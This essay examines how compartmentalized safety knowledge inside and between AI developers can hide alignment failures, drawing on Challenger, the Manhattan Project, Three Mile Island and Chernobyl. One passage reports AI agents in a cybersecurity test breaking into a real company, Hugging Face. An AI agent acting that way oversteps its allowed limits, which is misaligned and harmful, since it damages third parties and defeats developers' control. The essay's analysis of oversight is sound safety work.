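# Compartmentalization of safety knowledge within and between AI developers

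## What compartmentalization is and how it can hide a failure

Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing an organisation's knowledge so that each person or team receives only part of it. The Byzantines protected the recipe for Greek fire, their incendiary weapon, this way, and armies and intelligence services later made the practice systematic. It limits how many people can betray a secret and how much each of them can reveal. Companies that develop advanced AI also restrict who may know what, because they worry about rivals and spies. But this can scatter the facts needed to recognise a danger among people who may not compare them.

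The usual rule for dividing knowledge is need-to-know, under which people receive information only if their own task requires it. Under the White House's executive order *Access to Classified Information*, US government employees can see classified material only if officials have vetted and approved them and they also need it. So even a senior official with the highest clearance may have no right to open a particular file. This rule can make danger harder to spot because somebody has to decide in advance who needs what, and a person who would recognise a fault on seeing it can rarely prove the need beforehand. The preamble of a later White House order, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), states both that progress depends on information flowing freely within the government and to the public, and that national defence has required some of it to stay confidential.

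An AI developer can apply need-to-know through project clearances, which give employees permission to know about and discuss a particular project. OpenAI's version is reportedly called "information tenting".

### Three barriers

Inside a company, management limits what each team knows so that a departing employee or an intruder can take only a little information. These limits matter most for an internal-only model, which the company uses itself but has not released. Outside users can't find its faults, so the company's own staff have to, and perhaps only the few with the right clearance can look.

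Safety knowledge is also compartmentalized between competing companies. A developer that finds a fault in its model has commercial reasons not to disclose it, since a useful description may also reveal how the company trains or tests its systems. No single manager can solve this problem, because each company controls only what it discloses itself.

The last barrier separates companies from governments, independent researchers and the public. Companies sometimes make exceptions through structured access, giving chosen outsiders confidential information or access to a model under agreed limits.

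### From a warning sign to a decision

An alignment failure occurs when a model pursues a task or goal in a way its developers did not intend and would not approve. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Alignment failures differ from misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm, and from incompetence, where the model attempts the right thing and gets it wrong. Developers look for alignment failures with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They also read transcripts, which are records of individual model runs, including the model's actions and, if the developer keeps it, its written reasoning.

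A warning sign is an observation that would have revealed a failure before it did harm if someone had interpreted it correctly. Interpreting it correctly is hard because most odd lines in a transcript mean nothing, and people often learn only afterwards which one mattered. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are harder to overlook, but people can still take them as proof that the safeguards work.

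Catching a failure takes four steps. Somebody has to notice a sign, and somebody has to connect it to other signs, because one oddity by itself looks like noise. The concern then has to reach a person with the authority to stop the activity (escalation), and that person has to act. Each barrier can stop this process, but at different steps.

| Barrier | Observing | Joining | Escalating | Acting |
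|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between teams | Safety staff without clearance cannot open the transcripts | Each team treats its clue as a local oddity | The finder may not describe the problem to a manager outside the project | A manager halts one project and does not know of a similar one |
| Between competitors | Staff do not know what a rival has learned to look for | The same fault at two companies looks like two accidents | Little effect | One company stops and the others carry on |
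| Between companies and outsiders | Independent researchers cannot test an internal-only model | Nobody can compare incidents across the industry | Officials with the power to intervene hear nothing | Managers who prefer to wait face no outside pressure |

Secrecy affects the acting step least. A manager who has all the relevant information and does nothing has usually failed for some other reason, such as a deadline or disbelief. Joining is the step secrecy can most easily block, because it requires people to compare notes and a rule can forbid them from doing so.

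### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation helps to show the size of what is at stake on each side. All the inputs are invented.

Suppose an alignment failure leaves three clues, and three teams each see one of them. A team that sees one clue raises the alarm 10% of the time. A team that sees all three does so 80% of the time. If the teams may not talk to each other, the failure escapes notice only when all three stay quiet, so the chance of catching it is

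1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

Showing one team all three clues would raise that to 80%. The wall between the teams costs 53 percentage points.

Removing compartmentalization makes leaks more likely because more people know the secret. Suppose each informed person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. With *n* informed people, the yearly chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 2% for 20 people and 63% for 1,000.

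Whether openness is worthwhile depends on how bad a leak is compared with a missed failure, and on how often failures occur. If a failure occurs every ten years on average, opening the project to 1,000 people instead of 20 adds about 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of catching a failure and 61 to the yearly chance of a leak. That is worthwhile only if a missed failure does roughly twelve times as much damage as a leak. The company could instead add a review team of five people and show them all three clues. The chance of detection still rises to 80%, but the leak risk only goes from 2% to 2.5%, so the change is justified even if a missed failure does only about a tenth of the damage of a leak. On these numbers, the first few people who see everything provide nearly all the benefit while adding little of the risk.

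The 27% detection rate assumes that the three teams succeed or fail independently. But teams in one company share training, bosses and ideas about what is normal. If they always reacted alike, three teams would do no better than one, and the detection rate would be 10%. If no two teams ever raised the alarm over the same failure, the rate would be 30%, the highest possible. Since 27% is near the top of this range, assuming independence favors compartmentalization.

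The leak formula also assumes that leaks are independent and that every person poses an equal risk. In practice leaks may cluster, which would lower the 63% figure. A shared grievance can lead several employees to leak at once, and the risk of theft from a common server does not depend on how many people have read the file. On the other hand, a larger group probably includes people the company has vetted less carefully, which would raise the figure. The formula also counts every leak as equally bad, although someone who holds one clue can reveal less than someone who holds three. It therefore undervalues compartmentalization, which is meant largely to limit the damage from each leak.

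The most doubtful input, though, is the 80%. It takes for granted that once people may share their clues, they will.

### When nobody forbids the sharing

Secrecy is deliberate when a rule or an order stops people from sharing information, but information can also fail to spread when people are free to share it. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure, and its relations with its regulators, keep people from knowing and understanding what goes on in it.

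Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The cause was in the solid rocket boosters, whose rubber O-ring seals worked poorly in the cold. After the accident, critics accused managers at NASA, the US space agency, of breaking rules to hide the booster problem from their superiors. Vaughan reviewed a huge archive of NASA and contractor documents and concluded that the managers had followed the rules. Boosters had come back damaged from earlier flights, and each time the engineers and managers responsible for them had analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. Vaughan wanted to know why nobody outside that group had intervened.

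Failures can stay hidden partly because work in one part of a large organisation is mostly invisible from the others. Specialists write in terms that outsiders cannot follow, and executive summaries leave things out. Rules that guarantee everyone a copy of each document can make this worse, because the documents pile up and people stop reading them. NASA had set up a series of reviews before each launch to counter this, in which people from outside a work group challenged its analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers relied on briefings from the group whose work they were checking, so they could challenge only what that group showed them.

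The night before the launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a telephone conference about the cold forecast. Engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended against flying. The company's representatives then left the line to confer, and its managers came back with a recommendation to launch. People at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had been expecting a cancellation. Several participants had information that might have changed the outcome but said nothing, some out of deference and some because they had not worked on the boosters recently. After the accident, two investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear relationship. The figures had been available before the launch, but the people who had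 them never made that comparison.

In terms of the four steps, NASA observed the signs but failed to join them, even though no secrecy rule stood in the way. Vaughan attributes this partly to structure, but also to schedule pressure and the group's belief, built up over years, that the damage was normal. More sharing alone might not have helped, because the group passed up the hierarchy its conclusion that the risk was acceptable, and circulating that conclusion more widely would have spread the mistake. An AI developer could have the same problem if it circulates a one-page summary of an evaluation without the transcripts behind it.

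Knowing about the problem did not stop it from recurring. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. The investigating board's report echoed the Challenger findings, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Foam strikes had become as routine as O-ring damage had been. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) credits Vaughan with writing most of one chapter of that report, and lists structural secrecy among Vaughan's explanations for both losses.

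Both accidents happened at one agency and could reflect its peculiarities, but laboratory experiments suggest that the difficulty is more general. Psychologists use the term hidden profile for a problem in which the facts taken together favour one answer while each person's share of them favours another. For example, three people might be choosing between A and B, with seven equally good reasons for A and four for B. All three know the four reasons for B, but each knows only three of the reasons for A. They all start out preferring B, and they can discover that A is better only by thoroughly sharing what they know.

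Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave groups of four students a problem of this kind, in which they chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and each rival had four. In some groups every member read everything. In the others each member read only two of the best candidate's good points but all of the bad ones, though the group still had the full set between them. The researchers told all the participants that other members might know things they did not. Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose the best candidate, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In one of the divided conditions, support for the weaker candidate whom the handouts favoured rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% afterwards.

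Part of Stasser and Titus's explanation is that a fact four people know has four chances of coming up. If each person mentions a given fact they know 30% of the time (an invented figure), a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to bring up points in favour of what they already prefer.

*'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a 2012 meta-analysis in which Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind. Groups made better decisions when they brought out more of their members' unique information. The correlation was 0.56, which is large for psychology and corresponds to about 31% of the variation in decision quality. This doesn't prove that pooling information caused the better decisions, since capable groups may do both. But Stasser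 and Titus assigned people to conditions at random, so the way the facts were spread did cause their gap between 83% and 18%.

Reluctance to share does not seem to be the main obstacle. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid people for finding the best option, but their groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing. Their analysis points to limits in what people remembered from their reading. Even sharing every fact might not be enough. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would still fail, because people discount evidence against their first preference.

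Groups can still do better. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024), 23 of the 44 groups analysed solved a hidden profile. Procedure also helps. In one study that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups succeeded when they exchanged facts before stating preferences, compared with 7% when they began with preferences. Groups also improved when members knew who held which kind of information. Strict project clearance takes away that knowledge when it conceals who is working on a subject as well as what they have found, so a deliberate rule can make structural secrecy worse.

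In most of these experiments, people met briefly to solve a puzzle designed to mislead them. Clues to an alignment failure may instead each weakly suggest the right answer, as the worked model assumes. The experiments most resemble a real developer when everyone knows the reassuring facts (the model passed its evaluations, nothing has gone wrong so far) and only one team knows each worrying fact, a situation that does not seem unusual.

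Handing the monitoring to AI agents does not automatically remove the problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) begins with a case in which several agents each hold part of the evidence about a fault, one of them watching hardware sensors and another software errors. The researchers then tested 15 leading language models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Teams of agents with divided information answered 30.1% correctly, while single agents with all of it answered 80.7%. The agents settled early on what they all knew and did not consider what the others might have left unsaid. (The resemblance to the invented 27% and 80% is a coincidence.)

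The worked model therefore needs a correction. Suppose that lifting the ban on talking leads the teams to pool their clues only one time in five, close to the success rate of Stasser and Titus's divided groups, and that the rest of the time they carry on as though still apart. The detection rate is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 27%, or about 38%, which is 11 points higher than with the ban. The other 42 points of the gap between 27% and 80% depend on somebody bringing the clues together.

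### The question for each case

A fair test of whether secrecy hid a failure is whether anyone would have caught it sooner without the secrecy rule, but with the same workload, deadlines and beliefs about what was normal. Challenger does not meet this test, because there was no such rule to remove. In other cases, a refused request for a transcript is evidence that secrecy hid the failure, as is an engineer who kept quiet and gave the rule as the reason. If a warning reached someone with authority who did not read or believe it, that is evidence against. A lack of refused requests does not rule secrecy out, since people who have worked for years under need-to-know may have stopped asking.

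## The Manhattan Project

Unlike NASA, the American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War had explicit secrecy rules, and its staff asked for information and were refused it. The US Army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project and put Leslie Groves, a general in the Corps of Engineers, in command. Most of the work took place at three remote sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated the rare kind of uranium that can fuel a bomb. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, the other possible fuel. Staff at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

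The project's leaders wanted to keep Germany and Japan from learning of the bomb, from speeding up their own atomic work and from preparing for an attack. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes a passage in which Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and wrote that people should learn what their own work required "and nothing else". He also favored it because he believed it improved efficiency, since people would "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity.

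Groves's officers compartmentalized documents and orders as well as people. They divided up factory blueprints so that nobody could work out from one sheet what a plant was for, and they spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one Oak Ridge plant were given a plausible but false account of what they were making. High rank did not entitle anyone to information. In 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, the War Department briefed only seven congressional leaders. Groves was the only person who knew about the whole project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014).

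The sites exchanged information under written agreements. One, from June 1943, named the people who could talk to each other at Los Alamos and at the Chicago laboratory, which worked on reactors and plutonium. It barred them from discussing weapon design or production reactors. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official account of Los Alamos, describes the trouble such limits caused. In the summer of 1943 Los Alamos could not plan its work properly because it received vague and contradictory estimates of when fuel would arrive. Its governing board asked for a full-time representative at Oak Ridge, and in November it got permission for Oppenheimer to visit. A review committee also noticed that Los Alamos had learned "somewhat by accident" about uranium hydride, a compound it was considering as bomb material.

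### The hazard at Oak Ridge

Uranium-235, the kind that Oak Ridge was trying to collect, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of these neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain size, the critical mass, enough of them hit other nuclei to keep the reaction going. Early calculations at Los Alamos put the critical mass at 15 kilograms for uranium-235 metal inside a shell of ordinary uranium, which reflects some neutrons back.

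Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, and collisions with the hydrogen in water slow them down. Slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235, so uranium dissolved in water can become critical in a much smaller amount than solid metal can.

According to Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below*, physicists at Los Alamos took this for granted, but the officers responsible for Oak Ridge did not know it. Feynman was then a group leader at Los Alamos in his mid-twenties. He recalls that the Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, perhaps 20 kilograms, and had reasoned that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much purified material. Senior plant staff knew that they were separating uranium but not how a bomb worked. The people under them did not know what they were doing at all.

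The mistake was discovered because of an unrelated problem. Workers at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in their samples despite instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, an experimental physicist at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and watch. The Army refused, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information at Los Alamos. Segrè insisted, and when he got in he saw workers wheeling a tank of green liquid, which was uranium nitrate dissolved in water. They told him they would handle the purified material the same way, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode. According to Feynman, the Army took the alarm that followed as proof that it should never have let any information reach Oak Ridge.

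Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, Robert Christy's group calculated safe quantities for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to deliver the results but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes just across the wall in the next room, and neutrons can pass through walls.

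Staff could easily fix the problem by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing out the boxes. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give them these instructions without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that nobody could obey such rules without understanding how they worked. He added, using a line Oppenheimer had given him for emergencies, that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and let him explain.

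The explanation had effects that a list of rules might not have had. Oak Ridge staff set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers designed the next plant so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up. A few months later Feynman returned to check the blueprints, which he could not read. He pointed at a symbol to find out whether it was a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers then realized they had overlooked that possibility.

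### Checking Feynman's account

Feynman told the story about thirty years later to amuse an audience, and he probably improved the dialogue. But other records support the outline. Hawkins and colleagues list safety calculations among the work of the theoretical division, where Feynman and Christy worked, and mention others for one of the Oak Ridge plants. They also write that Los Alamos needed to know how the production plants measured uranium content, which fits the reason for Segrè's trip. A local tourism page, Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26 Year Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge*, dates Feynman's mission to 1944 and places it at Y-12, the plant that separated uranium with magnets.

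His physics is roughly right too. He put the dangerous quantity in water at less than a tenth of the dry quantity, then corrected himself to a hundredth. Modern American safety limits are about 20 kilograms for uranium-235 metal and a little under 0.8 kilograms for a solution, a ratio of about 26, so the correct figure is between his two. He exaggerates in saying that the plant would have blown up. A solution that goes critical heats up and bubbles, which tends to stop the reaction, but the radiation can kill anyone close by. At Y-12 in June 1958, enriched uranium solution drained into a drum and went critical. The accident irradiated eight workers, who all survived, and did not damage the building.

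Secrecy does not explain every gap in safety knowledge, because some of that knowledge did not exist yet. According to a short history by Hugh Paxton, a criticality specialist at Los Alamos, reprinted in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (1992), the designers of the wartime plants had no guidance on criticality because experiments had to wait until enriched uranium and plutonium became available. Los Alamos started to receive large samples only in late 1944. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)* reports that the physicist Dixon Callihan began work on the safety of Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant in late 1945. Early in 1946, Callihan and others from Oak Ridge stacked one-inch cubes of a uranium compound with plastic blocks to imitate what might collect in the plant if damp air leaked in.

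Paxton does not mention Segrè or Feynman. His account means that free exchange in 1943 could not have given Oak Ridge exact limits, since nobody had measured them. But the staff could have learned that water makes small quantities dangerous, and that would have been enough to make them ask for help. This case therefore meets the test that Challenger fails, because without the secrecy rule somebody would very likely have noticed the danger sooner. The Army had refused entry to the man who did notice it.

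Knowing the physics was not enough to keep people safe. Two Los Alamos physicists died in criticality accidents, in 1945 and 1946, although everyone involved understood the danger. They were doing the experiments by hand, which Paxton attributes to wartime urgency. Louis Slotin, who had advised on the Oak Ridge experiments, died in the second accident, when material that reflects neutrons slipped into place around a ball of plutonium. The laboratory then switched to remote control.

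Paxton's later advice on safety agrees with Feynman's stand against the colonel. Paxton argues that detailed rules from a distant authority make workers less alert, because the workers come to assume that someone else is taking care of them.

### The Navy's method

The separation between the Army and the Navy slowed the project. Oak Ridge had two main ways to enrich uranium, or raise its share of uranium-235. The Y-12 plant used magnets, and the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers. At the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, the physicist Philip Abelson was developing thermal diffusion, in which a liquid uranium compound fills the gap between a hot wall and a cold one. The lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, drift towards the hot wall and rise, so slightly richer liquid collects at the top. The equipment is simple but needs enormous amounts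 of steam.

President Roosevelt had given the bomb project to the Army and left the Navy out, and during 1943 the Army project largely lost touch with Abelson's progress. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer learned how far the Navy had got. He realised that its method could supply slightly enriched uranium for the other plants to finish enriching, and he wrote to Groves in April. Groves ordered a full-scale plant in June. Contractors built it in a hurry next to K-25, where Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology* lists it as S-50, and it began running in September. It raised the uranium-235 content from about 0.7% to a little under 0.9%, which gave the next plant up to a quarter more uranium-235 in every kilogram it processed.

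Estimates of the time lost by starting late are rough. A common estimate is that S-50, as built, brought the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb forward by about a week. Groves later wrote that if he had recognized the method's value, he would have started much sooner and built a bigger and better plant, which would have raised output appreciably in June and July 1945. This suggests that the late start lost days or weeks, and certainly not years.

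Secrecy explains only part of the delay in using thermal diffusion. Groves and his advisers reviewed the Navy's work in 1942 and early 1943 and rejected it because thermal diffusion alone could not produce bomb-grade uranium at a reasonable cost. They had considered it only as a replacement for the other methods, and had not asked whether it could supply them with partly enriched uranium. With more contact between the two programmes, somebody might have corrected this mistake earlier, but the people who made it already had the basic facts.

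### Open talk at Los Alamos

Groves allowed one large exception to compartmentalization, at Los Alamos. Many of the scientists Oppenheimer wanted had already worked under compartmentalization in other war laboratories, and they vigorously opposed it. Groves let scientists talk freely inside Los Alamos in exchange for unusually severe isolation from everyone outside. He also put Oppenheimer in charge of security policy there, so that the Army would not control what scientists told each other.

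Each week the scientific staff could attend a colloquium on the laboratory's problems and progress. Regular attendees would have a fairly complete picture of the work. Hawkins and colleagues concede that, of the laboratory's channels of communication, the colloquium was the hardest to justify on narrow technical grounds and seemed the most dangerous for security. They value it mainly for maintaining a sense of common effort. Speakers sometimes left out numbers, and much of the detailed exchange took place in seminars and conversation.

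Better evidence that openness helped with the design comes from the summer of 1944. One way to set off a bomb was to fire one piece of fuel into another with a gun. But Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors also contained plutonium-240, a form that splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. These would start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully joined, and the bomb would fizzle. One group's measurement had shown that a weapon another group was building would not work. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun and in August reorganised itself around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. Seth Neddermeyer had presented the first serious analysis of that idea at a meeting in April 1943, when almost nobody else believed in it. The news about plutonium-240 might have travelled more slowly if the groups had been sealed off from each other, although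 Oppenheimer could have passed it on himself.

Feynman gives an example that bears on Groves's claim about efficiency. A group of young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got special permission for Feynman to tell them. In the next three months they finished nine problems, nine times the earlier rate, and invented several of the methods that made this possible. Feynman credits the improvement entirely to telling the soldiers what they were working on, but some of it may have come from a change of leader, since he had just replaced one who had stopped supervising the work.

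The National Counterintelligence Center judges that Soviet intelligence got more useful information from the open laboratory at Los Alamos than from any other site, and American counterintelligence did not find out until the war was over. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, handed over a substantial part of the bomb's technical design. Theodore Hall, who had joined the laboratory as a teenage physicist, passed on information about implosion, which the public learned only in the 1990s. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant in a machine shop, described parts he had worked on.

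It is hard to say how much of this espionage stricter compartmentalization would have prevented. Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion and Hall on experiments with it, so each would have needed to know much of what he gave away. Greenglass had no science degree, so he could not attend the colloquium. His material was much cruder than Fuchs's, partly because he had seen less and partly because he understood less of it. Information also leaked from the compartmentalized sites. Employees at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet consulate by early 1943, and by April 1944 a Soviet agent had obtained considerable technical information from Chicago.

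The Army found no German spying on the project. Groves could fairly call that a success, though Germany may not have tried very hard.

### Did secrecy delay the bomb?

Leo Szilard, who was among the first physicists to press the US government to take up atomic research, told Congress after the war that "we could have had it eighteen months earlier". He blamed compartmentalization for a failure to realise that factories could make enough uranium-235 for bombs. If he was right, much of the fault lay with rules older than Groves's. Civilian research committees had been restricting information since June 1940, and the government was already considering ways to enrich uranium by the end of 1941, some nine months before Groves arrived. Better communication alone would not have produced a bomb by early 1944. Construction of the big Oak Ridge plants did not start until 1943, so the government would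 also have had to commit to building them far sooner than it did.

The historian Stanley Goldberg (1995) notes in *Groves and the Scientists* that histories of the bomb have made much of the scientists' performance at Los Alamos, while Groves saw their work as crucial but only one of many critical components. When secrecy made a physicist wait weeks for a document, the wait may not have delayed the bomb, because the project may still have lacked enough uranium.

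Many scientists shared Szilard's frustration. Edward Condon, a senior physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month and complained that the policy meant working with "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, who had worked at Chicago, granted in September 1945 that the Army officers had been right to be unrelenting, but said that secrecy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Franck's view seems closest to the evidence, which shows real losses but nothing on the scale of eighteen months.

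In December 1942, Arthur Compton, who directed the work at Chicago, had suggested a simple improvement: more "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization". Their role would have resembled that of the small review team in the worked model. If one of them had toured Oak Ridge regularly, discovering the hazard there would not have depended on the plant's trouble with its measurements.

Compton's reviewers would have known what to look for. Los Alamos had understood slow neutrons since it opened, Segrè recognised the danger as soon as he saw the tank, and the fix was some cadmium and more space between boxes. An AI developer may have no such expert to send, because nobody inside or outside the project has seen the failure before. It would then have to give people access to transcripts without knowing which of them, if any, could recognise the problem, and such access is hard to justify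 under a need-to-know rule.

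## Reactor warnings before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Engineers had seen the key fault behind each accident and described it in writing before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but the operators at both plants did not understand the danger. At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, about half of a reactor's core melted in March 1979, although little radioactive material escaped. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, a reactor exploded in April 1986 and contaminated large parts of Europe. Soviet officials had withheld part of what the Chernobyl staff needed to know, whereas state secrecy did not keep the warnings from the Three Mile Island operators.

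### The stuck valve

Babcock & Wilcox made both the Three Mile Island reactor and the one at Davis-Besse, in Ohio. In this kind of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady. It holds water with steam above it, and a relief valve at the top lets steam out if the pressure gets too high. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the fuel, so they inferred it from the level in the pressurizer.

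That method fails if the relief valve sticks open. Steam escapes and the pressure falls, so water elsewhere in the system starts to boil, and the bubbles push water up into the pressurizer. The gauge then shows plenty of water even though the reactor is running short.

Davis-Besse's valve stuck open in September 1977. Emergency pumps started adding water, but the operators saw the pressurizer filling and cut the flow. They had learned never to let it fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small disturbance can cause a damaging jump in pressure. The incident had no serious consequences. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) noted that the plant was running at only 9% power and that a backup valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes.

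In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, suggested to several managers that the company give its customers clearer guidance on when to cut back the emergency pumps. A colleague in customer service replied that the Davis-Besse operators had followed their training. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who ran the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a more forceful memo proposing new instructions for operators. Dunn warned that if the Davis-Besse reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the water would have dropped below the top of the fuel, possibly damaging the fuel.

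The customer service staff held the instructions back because they worried that leaving the pumps on might overfill the system, which operators had learned to avoid. It was a fair question, and Dunn's group could probably have settled it quickly. In August 1978 the head of customer service sent the question in writing to the manager responsible for how the plant's systems worked together. The manager treated it as routine, and it was still unresolved the following March.

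Other people had parts of the same warning. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, had worked out on paper how the pressurizer level could mislead operators. Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in the spring of 1978. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had investigated Davis-Besse. Yet the President's Commission found that before the 1979 accident nobody had told utilities what the operators should have done.

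The reactor at Three Mile Island was running at 97% power when its valve stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency pumps, as the Davis-Besse crew had done, and more than two hours passed before anyone shut the backup valve.

No rule stopped Dunn from discussing the problem, and managers in several departments had copies of the memos. The company may have been reluctant to tell its customers about a weakness, but the memos mainly record a technical disagreement that nobody was responsible for resolving. The case is closer to Vaughan's structural secrecy than to compartmentalization.

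### Control rods that raised the power

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which water flows through tubes in a large stack of graphite. The graphite keeps the chain reaction going by slowing neutrons. The water carries off heat, but it also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boils, the chain reaction can speed up and boil still more water. In most Western reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the reaction.

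Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, and in an emergency they shut the reactor down by inserting the rods into the core. In the RBMK, most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. While a rod was raised, the graphite kept water, which also absorbs neutrons, out of the channel, so lowering the rod had a larger effect. But the graphite was shorter than the core. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water underneath. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the channel. The absorbing part was still near the top, so for a few seconds the lower core absorbed fewer neutrons than it had before the rod moved.

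This hardly mattered when only a few rods were fully raised, but when nearly all of them were, the shutdown command could increase the power before reducing it. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, is the most useful official account. It revises the first report on the accident by the agency's advisers and reprints two Soviet investigations. One of these shows that the effect of a shutdown depended heavily on the rod margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. With a margin of about 30, a shutdown strongly slowed the chain reaction. With 15, it had only a weak effect in the first six seconds, and with 7, it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

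On the night of the accident the margin was about 8. The staff were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. At 1:23:40 a.m. somebody pressed the emergency shutdown button, and three seconds later the excessive-power alarms went off. The IAEA's advisers consider the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", though they think growing steam had also begun to raise the power.

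### What the designers knew

In November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK plant, at Leningrad, released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one of the tubes that held the fuel. The Soviet investigators whose report the IAEA reprinted were not convinced. They pointed out that experts convened by the ministry in charge of the design had advised it in 1976 to study the reaction's tendency to speed up as water boiled, and that the leading nuclear institute wanted a faster shutdown system. The investigators concluded that these experts had understood the design was to blame, but that the people in charge of running RBMK plants never learned the real causes.

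According to Nuclear Engineering International, regulations added after the Leningrad accident required the chief engineer's permission to keep running with a rod margin below 26, and a shutdown below 15. Staff at Chernobyl thought these limits were meant to help them keep the power even across the core, and did not know that a low margin also strengthened the steam effect. The margin was also hard to track, because the computer that calculated it was some 50 metres from the controls and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each result. The colonel at Oak Ridge had similarly wanted Feynman to hand over safety rules without explaining the physics behind them.

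In late 1983, tests of new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl revealed the rod effect directly. The Chernobyl reactor was Unit 4, which later exploded. The scientists responsible for the design warned that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". The chief design organisation told all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never imposed the limit. The IAEA's advisers write that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

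The Soviet plants did receive some information about the problem, but it did not make the danger clear to the operators. The Soviet investigators think the designers had not worked out how bad the consequences could be. Many specialists believed that the conditions required for such consequences would never occur.

### Blaming the operators

In August 1986 Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the cause of the Chernobyl accident was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, published that month, reports that analysts read the Soviet account as an admission that the steam effect had played a part. But the account left out the effect of the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found it plausible and based their first report on it. Some analysts abroad then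 had trouble reproducing the surge from steam alone and looked for another mechanism, which is how the rod effect became public. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

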